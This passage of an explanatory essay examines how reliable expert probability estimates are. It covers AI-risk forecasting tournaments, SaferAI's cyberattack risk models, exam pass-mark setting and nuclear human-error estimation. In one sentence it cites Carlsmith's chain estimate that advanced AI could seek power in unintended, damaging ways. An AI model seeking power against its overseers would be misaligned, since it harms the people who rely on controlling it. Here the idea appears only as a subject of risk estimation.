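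Experts in a related field don't necessarily have a good sense of such numbers. Karger recalls that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she called herself an optimist and put the chance at perhaps 15%.

The format effect makes Koessler and colleagues' warning about artificially low estimates more worrying. A company could get lower estimates by choosing the format that produces smaller numbers, without pressuring its experts or hiding evidence. It could defend the choice as good practice, since giving people known probabilities to compare with is sensible.

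### The forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI also scored higher than expected on three standard tests.

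| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four events are closely related, because a general improvement in language models would cause all of them, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied together. Doing so would give all four a combined chance of about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 using the experts'. The events are better evidence of one large mistake about the speed of AI progress than of four separate mistakes, and they can't show how well calibrated either group is in general.

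The groups made the opposite mistake about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change, although the groups' median forecasts may have been slightly more accurate.

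The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of risk by 2100, so these results give little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are a small reason to trust them more, but predicting what AI will be able to do is a different task from predicting whether it will kill people.

Faster progress should raise most people's estimates of the risk. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction from AI by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put it at 1%, compared with their median of 0.225% in the tournament, which didn't include that condition. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. So agreeing that such AI was coming would have narrowed the gap between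 the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold. All these figures are also old, because participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

### Building an estimate from parts

Researchers can split the path to a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply, instead of asking for the overall probability directly. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed this approach furthest for cyberattacks, where companies and police have records of past crimes.

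*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of one step in a cyberattack, in which a gang that has already tricked its way into a large company's network has to build and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of success at 25% without AI. Cybersecurity experts then estimated how much an AI model would help, given the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, so the researchers could choose five of increasing difficulty, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

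The experts thought AI models of the time would raise the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. Much of that spread came from disagreement between two discussion groups. Group A thought an AI able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help gangs with limited skills, while Group B thought neat puzzles have little to do with the messy work of a real attack. Both groups' average estimates tended to rise with puzzle difficulty, but Group A's rose much more.

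The rising trend is weaker evidence of good ranking than it looks. The researchers presented the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some experts felt pushed to raise their number each time, though at least two of them resisted. One expert put the gang's chances at 45% with an AI that could solve a 42-minute puzzle, but at 40% with an AI that could solve a 123-minute puzzle, because the longer puzzle seemed more tedious than creative. The study was also very small. Seven experts answered every question, and the analysis excluded two of them because they had misread what was being asked.

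The experts were adjusting a starting figure of 25%, which was itself a forecast and so can't serve as a fixed reference point. Going from 25% to 35% with AI's help multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6. If the true starting figure were 5%, the same multiplier would raise it only to about 8%. Experts could therefore be right about how much AI helps and still be far off about how often gangs succeed.

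### From one step to nine models

SaferAI then built complete models of nine kinds of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage per year as

$$\text{damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its probability is

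$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots P(s_n \mid s_1,\dots,s_{n-1})$$

where each term is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. That condition matters. Suppose that half of all gangs can do both of two steps and the other half can do neither. Each step then succeeds half the time, and someone who multiplied these figures would get 25%. But a gang that manages the first step always manages the second, so the right answer is 50%. Where attackers have two independent ways to complete a step, the model combines them as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). Two methods with a 30% chance each give 51%.

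For every uncertain quantity, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A computer fitted a curve to these answers and drew thousands of random values from it. This avoids the common mistake of multiplying the best guesses. Suppose an expert thinks a gang most likely makes 2 attempts a year but could make anywhere from 1 to 30. The type of curve Murray and colleagues use for quantities has an average of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, which here is 6.5 attempts. Using the most likely figure instead would understate the expected damage by a factor of more than three.

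Nine experts estimated values for one of the nine models, which describes ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They agreed far less about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Jurors had similar difficulty agreeing on dollar amounts. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, but quantities have no such limit, so one expert could estimate 50 attackers and another 5,000. The experts also disagreed more when they imagined more capable AI.

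Even one model needed up to 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, so Murray and colleagues tried replacing the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary specialists and had it answer as each of them. Its probability estimates were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were often much lower, and the gap in total risk grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Claude's answers also showed less uncertainty than the experts'.

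Nobody knows whether the people or the AI came closer to the truth. The matching probabilities are some reassurance, but the people and the AI may have drawn on the same published reports. The five imaginary specialists are one model playing different roles, so their agreement with one another is little evidence of accuracy. Murray and colleagues had one human expert check all the AI's figures, which should catch absurd numbers but not a modest error in the same direction throughout.

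In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet, so a regulator could not reasonably compare them with a risk threshold. The researchers hope publishing the figures will let other experts find exactly where they disagree.

### How errors in the parts combine

A well-known chain of this kind comes from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the chance that advanced AI systems will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways by 2070. Hadshar lists the four steps. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%), there are strong incentives to build and use them (80%), safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive (40%), and some of the dangerous ones cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars (65%). Multiplying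 gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 = 0.135$$

or about 14%. Now suppose that each figure is off by 10 percentage points, which would be a respectable result for a question of this kind.

| True values of the four steps | Product |
|---|---|
| As Carlsmith stated them: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% | 13.5% |
| All 10 points lower: 55%, 70%, 30%, 55% | 6.4% |
| All 10 points higher: 75%, 90%, 50%, 75% | 25.3% |
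| Two higher and two lower: 75%, 70%, 50%, 55% | 14.4% |

Errors in different directions nearly cancel, but if they are all in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of about two, and the highest and lowest products differ by a factor of four.

The reason is easiest to see with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the stated figure for step i is e^{ε_i} times the true one, then

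$$\log(\text{stated product}) = \log(\text{true product}) + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$$

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, while an error that all the steps share grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each step is typically off by a factor of 1.2, a chain of four steps will be off by a factor of about 1.4 when the errors are unrelated and 2.1 when they all point the same way. For ten steps, the factors are 1.8 and 6.2.

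When one person estimates every step, the errors are likely to run in the same direction, because someone who is gloomy about AI will probably be gloomy throughout. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing all the values in each simulated run from the same expert. The resulting range reflects the disagreement between pessimists and optimists instead of averaging it away at each step, but it doesn't capture errors that all the experts share.

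Multiplying probabilities also makes it harder to prove that a model is safe. A safety argument gets weaker with each claim it depends on, just as a chain of events leading to harm gets less likely with each step. If ten independent claims are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is only about 90%. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, a company would need to be about 99.99% sure of each claim, and few people can judge the difference between 99% and 99.99%.

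### Many narrow questions or one direct question

Supporters of splitting up the question can point to the format effect. People have plenty of experience with events that happen 10% or 50% of the time and almost none with events that happen once in a million. A 1 in 10,000 risk may consist of four steps that each have a 10% chance, and people can think about 10%. If the true chance of each step is 20%, the combined estimate will be 16 times too low, which is a large error but much smaller than a factor of 750,000.

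Narrow questions also make it easier to use evidence. Researchers can look up how often attackers get past a company's defences, and if a model predicts ten times more damage next year, they can check that prediction against the next year's crime figures. Records help much less with unprecedented events. If nobody has carried out some kind of attack in 30 years, its yearly probability is unlikely to be above about 10%, but it could be anywhere below that.

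Critics object that people who have no idea how likely a step is tend to choose a number near the middle of the scale. The answer then depends on the number of steps. Four steps at 50% give 6%, and ten give 0.1%. Someone who wants a low number can get one by dividing the path into more steps. A chain also counts only one path to disaster. If there are five others that nobody has thought of, the total could be much too low even if the estimate for every step is right.

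Narrow questions have done little to settle disagreements either. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants each spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand one another's arguments well. The researchers then looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer. The best question they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap.

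The groups did agree on some points. Both put the chance of AI outperforming people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100 at about 90%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly terrible outcome, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the 250-fold disagreement was therefore about when disaster might come, which would not have shown up if they had been asked only about 2100. These answers don't show which group's estimate for 2100 is right.

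None of these studies compares the two methods on catastrophes with known outcomes, so the dispute remains open. Splitting the question into parts seems clearly better for cyberattacks, where many of the parts can be checked. The case for splitting is weaker for human extinction, and it would make sense to ask both ways. If a person answers 5% directly but their estimates for the steps multiply to 0.05%, they have made a mistake somewhere, and finding it may be more useful than either number.

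### Replacing the single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a probability is often the wrong thing to ask for. Lohn imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so the evidence supports a star with strength 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know. You might estimate the probability of a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has one.

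For AI risk, Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the implied probability is C/(C + N). Two experts can therefore have the same implied probability but report very different levels of ignorance.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
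|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

This improves on asking for one number. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both experts would not learn that the second is mostly guessing. Knowing that, the policymaker might pay for research in one case and for safeguards in the other. Lohn accepts that ordinary probabilities often work for cyberattacks, which are common enough to produce statistics, and mainly criticizes their use for events without a history.

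But the three numbers need calibration as much as a probability does. An expert who has trouble telling 1% from one in a million will have the same trouble with C and N, and no record of outcomes could show that an expert's ignorance should have been 0.9 instead of 0.996. Lohn also suggests scaling down an expert's certainty according to the expert's reliability, but someone has to choose the reliability figure too.

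A risk threshold would become harder to apply. Under a 1% limit, the second expert's Belief of 0.1% would pass, but the probability of 25% and the Plausibility of 99.7% would both fail. A regulator who relied on Belief would allow almost any technology too new to have left evidence of harm, and one who relied on Plausibility would forbid it.

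## Examiners setting pass marks

Exam boards also use expert estimates to set an absolute limit, the pass mark, and those estimates are far easier to check than the odds of a catastrophe. Within weeks of an exam, the candidates' answers show how hard each question was. As with jury awards, nothing shows what the pass mark should have been, but the answers show how well the judges who set it understood the questions.

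### The Angoff method

Many medical and vocational exams use a method that the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of judges, usually teachers or question writers, first picture a minimally competent candidate, someone who knows just enough to pass. For each question, every judge estimates the share of such candidates who would answer correctly. One judge's estimates add up to the score that this judge expects from a minimally competent candidate, and the average of these totals across the panel becomes the pass mark. With J judges and n questions, where p_ij is judge j's estimate for question i,

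$$\text{pass mark} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}$$

The minimally competent candidate, like the entry-level researcher in Anthropic's capability threshold, gives judges a familiar figure to compare with. But *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* warns that judges may picture very different people.

Suppose that a test has five questions, and that every judge puts them in the right order but estimates 15 percentage points too high.

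| Question | Minimally competent candidates who would answer correctly | Every judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 40% | 55% |
| Pass mark | 3 out of 5 | 3.75 out of 5 |

These judges agree completely, and their estimates correlate perfectly with the truth. But on a 100-question paper with the same mix of questions, they would set the pass mark at 75 when it should be 60. A candidate exactly at the standard should have about an even chance of passing, but with the judges' pass mark that chance would be well under 1%, assuming answers to different questions are independent.

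### How well judges estimate difficulty

*Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998) tested the method's assumptions under favourable conditions. In the study, 26 sixth-grade teachers estimated how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on a district-wide science test of 50 questions. The teachers were more accurate about their pupils overall than about the borderline pupils, who are the ones that matter for setting a pass mark, but they weren't very accurate about either.

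In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, eight judges' estimates for borderline students were off by an average of 14 percentage points per question on each of two 90-question tests. That average ignores whether the estimates were too high or too low. If they were all too high or all too low, the pass mark would be wrong by nearly 13 marks, but unrelated errors would mostly cancel out.

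Judges on one panel can differ widely in how strict they are. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) had ten lecturers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates judge a 120-question exam after two hours of training. The most lenient lecturer would have set the pass mark at 59% (71 questions) and the strictest at 81% (97 questions). Five language models given the same training slides and student grades stayed between 66% and 72%. Both panels averaged about 69%, but their agreement doesn't show that 69% was the right pass mark.

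Judges also get the order only partly right. The lecturers' average estimates correlated at 0.44 with the share of students who answered each question correctly, and the language models' at 0.55. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, treats 0.6 as typical of published studies. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that judges put about 70% of pairs of questions in the right order, and 0.44 means about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

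There is also a common pattern in the errors. According to research that Bramley cites, judges tend to think easy questions are harder than they are and hard questions easier, so their estimates are too close together. Humphry and others suggest stretching the estimates away from 50%:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = 50\% + k\,(\text{estimate} - 50\%)$$

with k above 1. This assumes that judges are right on average about questions that half of the candidates would get right, which Bramley finds plausible but in need of evidence. The correction would be no use to the panel in the five-question example. Its estimates already have the right spread, and it gives 65% to the question whose true figure is 50%.

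### Discussion and performance data

Many boards add a second round, in which judges discuss and revise their estimates. *Insights into the Angoff method* (Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment by Brian Clauser and others in which discussion brought the judges' estimates closer together but no closer to candidates' actual results. A judge who wrongly expects 75% of borderline candidates to know an answer learns little from colleagues who expect 80%, just as jurors can't tell one another what a punishment rating is worth in dollars.

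Shulruf and colleagues also simulated 4,900 panels for which they knew the correct pass mark. A second round in which judges only influenced one another barely changed the average error. Agreement among a panel's judges was a poor sign of accuracy, since the amount of disagreement explained only about 5% of the variation in the panel's error. The simulation probably overstates the accuracy of large panels, because it assumes that strict and lenient judges balance out on average.

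Real results should be more useful than colleagues' opinions, so some boards show judges how candidates did on each question. Critics object that judges then copy the figures. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin tested this in two experiments with a medical licensing exam, reported in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (2009). They gave the judges accurate data for some questions and altered data for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases, so their own knowledge of the subject did little to stop them from relying on false figures.

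If judges copied accurate data, their estimates for individual questions would improve, but the pass mark would depend on who took the exam. If this year's candidates are weak, fewer of them answer each question correctly, the judges lower their estimates, and the pass mark falls even though the questions are no harder. Withholding the data isn't a good solution either. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* (McManus, Chis and colleagues, 2014) cites research suggesting that judges rely too much on the data when they have them, and that their estimates are close to random when they don't. A correlation of 0.6 is better than "close to random" implies, but the description is fair for some panels.

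Hoffman (2010) marked the judges' rating scale with questions whose difficulty was known from real results. A judge could then decide, for example, that a new question was a little harder than one that 70% of candidates got right. The average ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.73 with real difficulty, somewhat better than usual.

### Ranking old and new questions together

A board satisfied with last year's pass mark only needs to know how much harder or easier this year's test is. Judges could estimate this by comparing questions from the two tests. If they think every question is 15 points easier than it is, they make the same error on both tests, and it cancels out when they compare them.

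Curcin, Black and Bramley tried this at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, with vocational exams in road haulage and in administration (*Standard maintaining by expert judgment on multiple-choice tests*, 2009). Each test had 30 questions. Four to seven judges, most of whom normally sat on the Angoff panels, received packs of four questions, two from an old test and two from a new one. They ranked the questions in each pack from hardest to easiest for candidates in general, without seeing any results. Ranking four questions gives six pairwise comparisons, so each exercise produced between 720 and 1,050 comparisons.

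A Bradley-Terry model turned the comparisons into a perceived difficulty d_i for every question. Curcin and colleagues then treated these figures as real difficulties and calculated the score that a candidate of ability θ should get on each test:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_i \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta - d_i))}$$

In September 2008, the pass mark for road haulage was 20, the expected score for a candidate with an ability of 0.95. The same candidate's expected score on the December test was 20.85, so the new pass mark was 21.

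| Exam | Official pass mark | Angoff panel | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road haulage, December 2008 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Road haulage, March 2009 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Administration, April 2009 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Administration, June 2009 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

The rankings look good here, especially since the official marks also took account of how many candidates would pass. Still, small differences in the pass mark matter. In June 2009, 62% of administration candidates passed at the official mark of 21, but 80% would have passed at the rankings' figure of 19. Errors can also accumulate from one exam to the next, because the rankings' June figure was based on their own April figure. Starting from the official April mark of 20 would have given about 20 for June.

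The rankings look much worse when compared with the real difficulty of each question. The table below gives the correlations. The judges ranked two of the tests twice, months apart, and made the direct estimates before discussing them or seeing any data.

| Test | Direct estimates | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Road haulage, September 2008 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Road haulage, December 2008 | 0.36 | −0.23, then 0.06 |
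| Road haulage, March 2009 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Administration, November 2008 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Administration, April 2009 | 0.53 | 0.34 both times |
| Administration, June 2009 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Direct estimates did better than rankings on five of the six tests, the opposite of what we would expect if comparing were easier. The measure of real difficulty should have favoured the rankings, because it covered all candidates while the direct estimates were only about borderline ones. But the judges had more practice with direct estimation (the Angoff method), and for the newer test in each exercise they had already ranked the questions before estimating. There were also few judges, so the results give reason to doubt that comparing is always easier but don't prove that estimating is better.

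When the judges ranked the same test again, their two sets of perceived difficulties correlated at 0.66, so lack of care doesn't explain the poor rankings. Their opinions about which haulage questions were hard were fairly stable, but almost unrelated to which questions candidates got wrong.

The haulage rankings reproduced the official pass marks exactly, which was possible because the calculation depends only on the overall distribution of difficulties, as Curcin, Black and Bramley (2010) point out in *Towards a suitable method for standard-maintaining in multiple-choice tests*. If the judges' figures have the same average and spread as the real ones, the pass mark comes out right even if every question is in the wrong place. When two tests are about equally hard, judges who can't tell which questions are harder may also get the right pass mark.

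The unit of perceived difficulty also depends on how consistently the judges choose, as it does on any Bradley-Terry scale. An old test might have 30 equally hard questions and a pass mark of 18, and a new test might have 30 questions that are all somewhat harder. If judges call a new question harder than an old one in 62% of comparisons, the gap in perceived difficulty is 0.5 and the new pass mark is about 14. If more consistent judges do so in 73% of comparisons, the gap is 1 and the pass mark is about 11. In *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining*, Benton (2020) sees little justification for treating perceived difficulty as real difficulty, because how often judges call a question harder is a different quantity from how often candidates get it wrong.

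Curcin and colleagues extended the trial to A-levels, the exams that English students take at the end of school. In Critical Thinking, eight experts agreed very closely, and their rankings correlated at 0.47 to 0.67 with real difficulty. In Biology the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.52. The researchers also asked 194 Critical Thinking students to rank the questions by how hard they found them. The students' rankings correlated at 0.83 and 0.89 with the experts' on the two tests but at only about 0.55 with real difficulty, which suggests that both groups shared an idea of what a hard question looks like that was only partly right.

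Examiners seem to do better when they compare candidates' work. In earlier Cambridge studies, rankings of completed exam papers correlated at 0.8 or 0.9 with the original marks. That may be because examiners often judge answers but rarely judge difficulty. However, marks are also examiners' judgments, so the rankings should agree with them anyway. In *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement*, comparisons of candidates' papers closely matched the real difference in difficulty between two mathematics exams but not between two science exams.

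### What a few candidates can show

The strongest challenge to both methods is that even a few candidates' answers may be a better guide to difficulty than expert opinion. Benton used judges' comparisons of questions from six mathematics papers for GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. More than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper, so their results gave the real difficulties. The difficulty scale based on the judges' comparisons correlated with these at 0.26 to 0.57. Benton then estimated how hard each question was using only the answers of small random samples of candidates. One candidate's answers typically did about as well as the judges, and five candidates' answers virtually always did better. Bramley makes the same point about expert estimates in general, for samples of fewer than ten candidates.

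One person's right and wrong answers seem far too crude for this, but a rough calculation shows why they work. Suppose that each question is simply right or wrong, that the average share of correct answers is p, and that this share varies between questions with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between real difficulty and the results of n random candidates is then about

$$r_n = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \dfrac{p(1-p) - s^2}{n}}}$$

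In the GCSE papers, the average question was answered correctly by about 50% of candidates, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across questions. With those figures, the success rate of a random sample of candidates on each question would correlate with the success rate of all candidates at 0.44 for a sample of one, 0.57 for two, 0.74 for five and 0.84 for ten. A typical Angoff panel's estimates correlate at 0.6, so they indicate the relative difficulty of questions about as well as the results of two or three candidates.

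Benton also shows that a high correlation can mislead. In a study of mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, judges' rankings correlated at about 0.8 with real difficulty, and the researchers concluded that judges could tell easy questions from hard ones quite well. The correlation for one of the haulage tests was only 0.18, but predictions based on the rankings would typically miss by 19 percentage points for the SAT questions and 17 for the haulage questions. The SAT questions varied much more in difficulty, which made them easier to rank but did not make the individual predictions more accurate.

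Rankings could still be useful if a board converted them into predicted results. The board knows how difficult last year's questions really were, so it can fit a line relating perceived difficulty to real results and use it to predict results on the new questions. Last year's questions act as anchors, much as tasks with known error rates do in nuclear safety. If last year's candidates averaged 50 out of 100 and the line predicts that they would average 55 on the new test, the pass mark should rise by about 5.

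Benton worked out how accurate this would be. Each prediction is typically wrong by about 20% of the question's marks. If the errors are unrelated, the error in the whole test is

$$0.2\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}$$

where m_i is the number of marks for question i. One of the GCSE papers had twelve 1-mark questions, ten 2-mark, four 3-mark and four 4-mark. The squares add up to 152, so the error is about 2.5 marks, and the 95% range for a grade boundary is about ten marks wide on a 60-mark paper. This is the best case, because it assumes that the questions in one test aren't systematically harder than they look.

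In another check, Benton randomly split a 100-mark paper into two 50-mark halves, 100 times. In 28 of the splits, the wrong half came out as harder on the judges' figures. Tossing a coin would have been wrong about 50 times, so the judges did better than chance. But boards already write each year's paper to the same specification, and the rankings were hardly more informative than assuming that this year's paper is as hard as last year's. Benton suggests that they could be "an expensive way of deciding that we ought to keep grade boundaries fixed".

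Boards have reasons not to try out questions on candidates beforehand, since the questions may leak and volunteers may not try hard. The worry about effort may be exaggerated. England's Standards and Testing Agency tries out its primary school questions on about a thousand pupils, and for one mathematics test the question difficulties in the trial correlated at about 0.98 with those in the real exam.

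### Carrying the pass mark over with real answers

Using candidates' results to find equivalent marks on two tests is called equating. It is harder than estimating the difficulty of questions within one test, because different people usually take the two tests and one group may be more able. A common solution is to give both groups a set of shared questions. Bramley used a version that matches scores by how far they lie from the average, first from the old test to the shared questions and then from the shared questions to the new test:

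$$v = \bar v_A + \frac{s_{v,A}}{s_{x,A}}(x - \bar x_A), \qquad y = \bar y_B + \frac{s_{y,B}}{s_{v,B}}(v - \bar v_B)$$

Here x, v and y are scores on the old test, the shared questions and the new test, A and B are the two groups, bars mark averages and s is the standard deviation. In Bramley's data, group A averaged 33.00 on the old test (standard deviation 13.39) and 10.30 on the shared questions (3.50), so a pass mark of 45 on the old test corresponds to 13.44 on the shared questions. Group B averaged 9.72 on the shared questions (3.34) and 31.29 on the new test (11.86), so the equivalent pass mark on the new test is 44.5. The correct figure, which Bramley calculated from all 15,731 candidates' answers, was 44.2.

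Those groups contained thousands of people. To see how well small samples would work, Bramley repeated the calculation 1,000 times with 90 candidates per test and compared the results with simulated Angoff panels. Both tests had 60 marks.

| Method | Within one mark, low pass mark | Within one mark, high pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff panel, typical correlation of 0.6 | 49% | 52% |
| Angoff panel, optimistic correlation of 0.9 | 77% | 81% |
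| 90 candidates per test, from three schools | 53% | 52% |
| 90 candidates per test, chosen at random | 61% | 69% |

A typical panel did about as well as equating with 90 candidates from three schools, a much better result for the judges than Benton's. This is partly because equating also has to allow for the difference in ability between the groups, and would be much more accurate if one group took both tests. But the simulation also assumed that the judges' estimates had the right average and spread, and that their only errors were in how they placed individual questions. It therefore left out the kind of error in the five-question example, which would move the pass mark on a 60-mark test by 9 marks.

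MRCP(UK), the exam for physicians in the United Kingdom, now sets its pass marks by equating instead of by judges' estimates. Its examiners used to combine Angoff estimates with limits on the acceptable pass rate. In 9 of 24 sittings of the second written paper, the result fell outside those limits, so they used the nearest limit. From 2008 for the first paper and 2010 for the second, the board reused some questions from earlier exams and used their known difficulties to place new candidates on the same scale as earlier ones. McManus and colleagues report that results on the first paper then predicted results on the second better than before. This is a rare check of a pass mark against something outside the exam, but candidates may also have changed over those years, so the new method may not explain all of the improvement.

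The pass mark for the first paper is now 521, on a scale where the original candidates averaged 500. The board derived that mark from who had passed and failed the last exam under the old system, so equating now maintains a standard that the judges chose.

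## Error probabilities in nuclear plants from comparisons and anchors

In the early 1980s, nuclear safety analysts had to estimate the probabilities of mistakes that almost nobody had counted. One of their ideas was to have experts compare tasks, then use a few tasks with known error rates as anchors to convert the comparisons into probabilities.

The analysts needed these numbers for probabilistic risk assessment, which splits an accident into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines them, as SaferAI later did for cyberattacks. Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984) explain in *SLIM-MAUD* that early assessments dealt mainly with equipment. An engineer can estimate how likely a valve is to fail by dividing its past failures by the number of times it operated. But human errors, made worse by poor design, led to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which made it clear that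 the assessments also needed probabilities for operators' mistakes.

Operators' errors were much harder to count, partly because operators often kept quiet about them for fear of blame. The same visible mistake, such as a valve left shut, could also have different causes. The operator might not have known which valve to open, or might have mistaken the situation for a similar one, and nobody can observe that kind of confusion directly. Most of the available error rates came from production lines and laboratory experiments with simple actions, which may be poor guides to a control room in an emergency.

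### From choices to probabilities

In the paired comparison method, experts see two tasks at a time and pick the one in which an operator is more likely to make an error. *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984) sets out the calculation for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, using Thurstone's model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but based on the normal distribution.

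Suppose 20 experts compare six tasks. For each pair, the analyst takes the share of experts who picked task A over task B and finds the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. If 15 of the 20 pick A, the share is 75% and the point is 0.67. An even split gives 0. A task's score is the average of its points across all six tasks, counting 0 for the task against itself.

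If all 20 experts pick A, the z-score for that proportion is infinite, so Comer and colleagues replace 100% with 41/42, which gives 1.98. With ten experts they would use 21/22, which gives 1.69. The apparent gap between two tasks that all the experts rank the same way therefore depends on how many experts took part. For this reason, they advise against comparing an error that happens half the time with errors that happen less than once in ten. They also advise comparing only similar kinds of tasks, so reading a display would not be in the same set as operating a whole system.

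To turn these scores into probabilities, the analyst again assumes a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the probability,

$$\log_{10} p = a s + b$$

and finds a and b from the anchors. Take a scale on which higher scores mean safer tasks, with one anchor at a score of 2 and an error probability of 1 in 100, and another at a score of 6 and 1 in 10,000. The line is then log₁₀ p = −1 − 0.5s, and a task at 4 has an error probability of 1 in 1,000. If the second anchor's true probability is 1 in 1,000, every estimate except the first anchor's changes.

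| Score | If the second anchor is 1 in 10,000 | If it is really 1 in 1,000 | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first anchor) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 316 | 3.2 times |
| 6 (second anchor) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |

The error shrinks between the anchors and grows beyond them. In general, if the analyst's figures for the anchors at s₁ and s₂ are k₁ and k₂ times the true ones, the estimate for a task at s is too high by a factor of

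$$k_1^{\,(s_2-s)/(s_2-s_1)} \times k_2^{\,(s-s_1)/(s_2-s_1)}$$

Between the anchors, both exponents lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate can't be further off than the worse of the two anchors. At a score of 10, the exponents are −1 and 2, so if the first anchor is twice too high and the second is half what it should be, the estimate is an eighth of the true value. If both anchors are wrong by the same factor in the same direction, every estimate is off by that factor too.

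The straight line can be wrong too, even with perfect anchors. Suppose the true curve passes through both anchors but bends slightly, so that the task at 4 has an error probability of 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the same bend continues, the task at 10 has a probability of about 1 in 68,000 instead of 1 in a million. An analyst could detect the bend with a third anchor at 4, but only by knowing that task's error probability to better than a factor of 1.4.

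### Rating the conditions instead of the tasks

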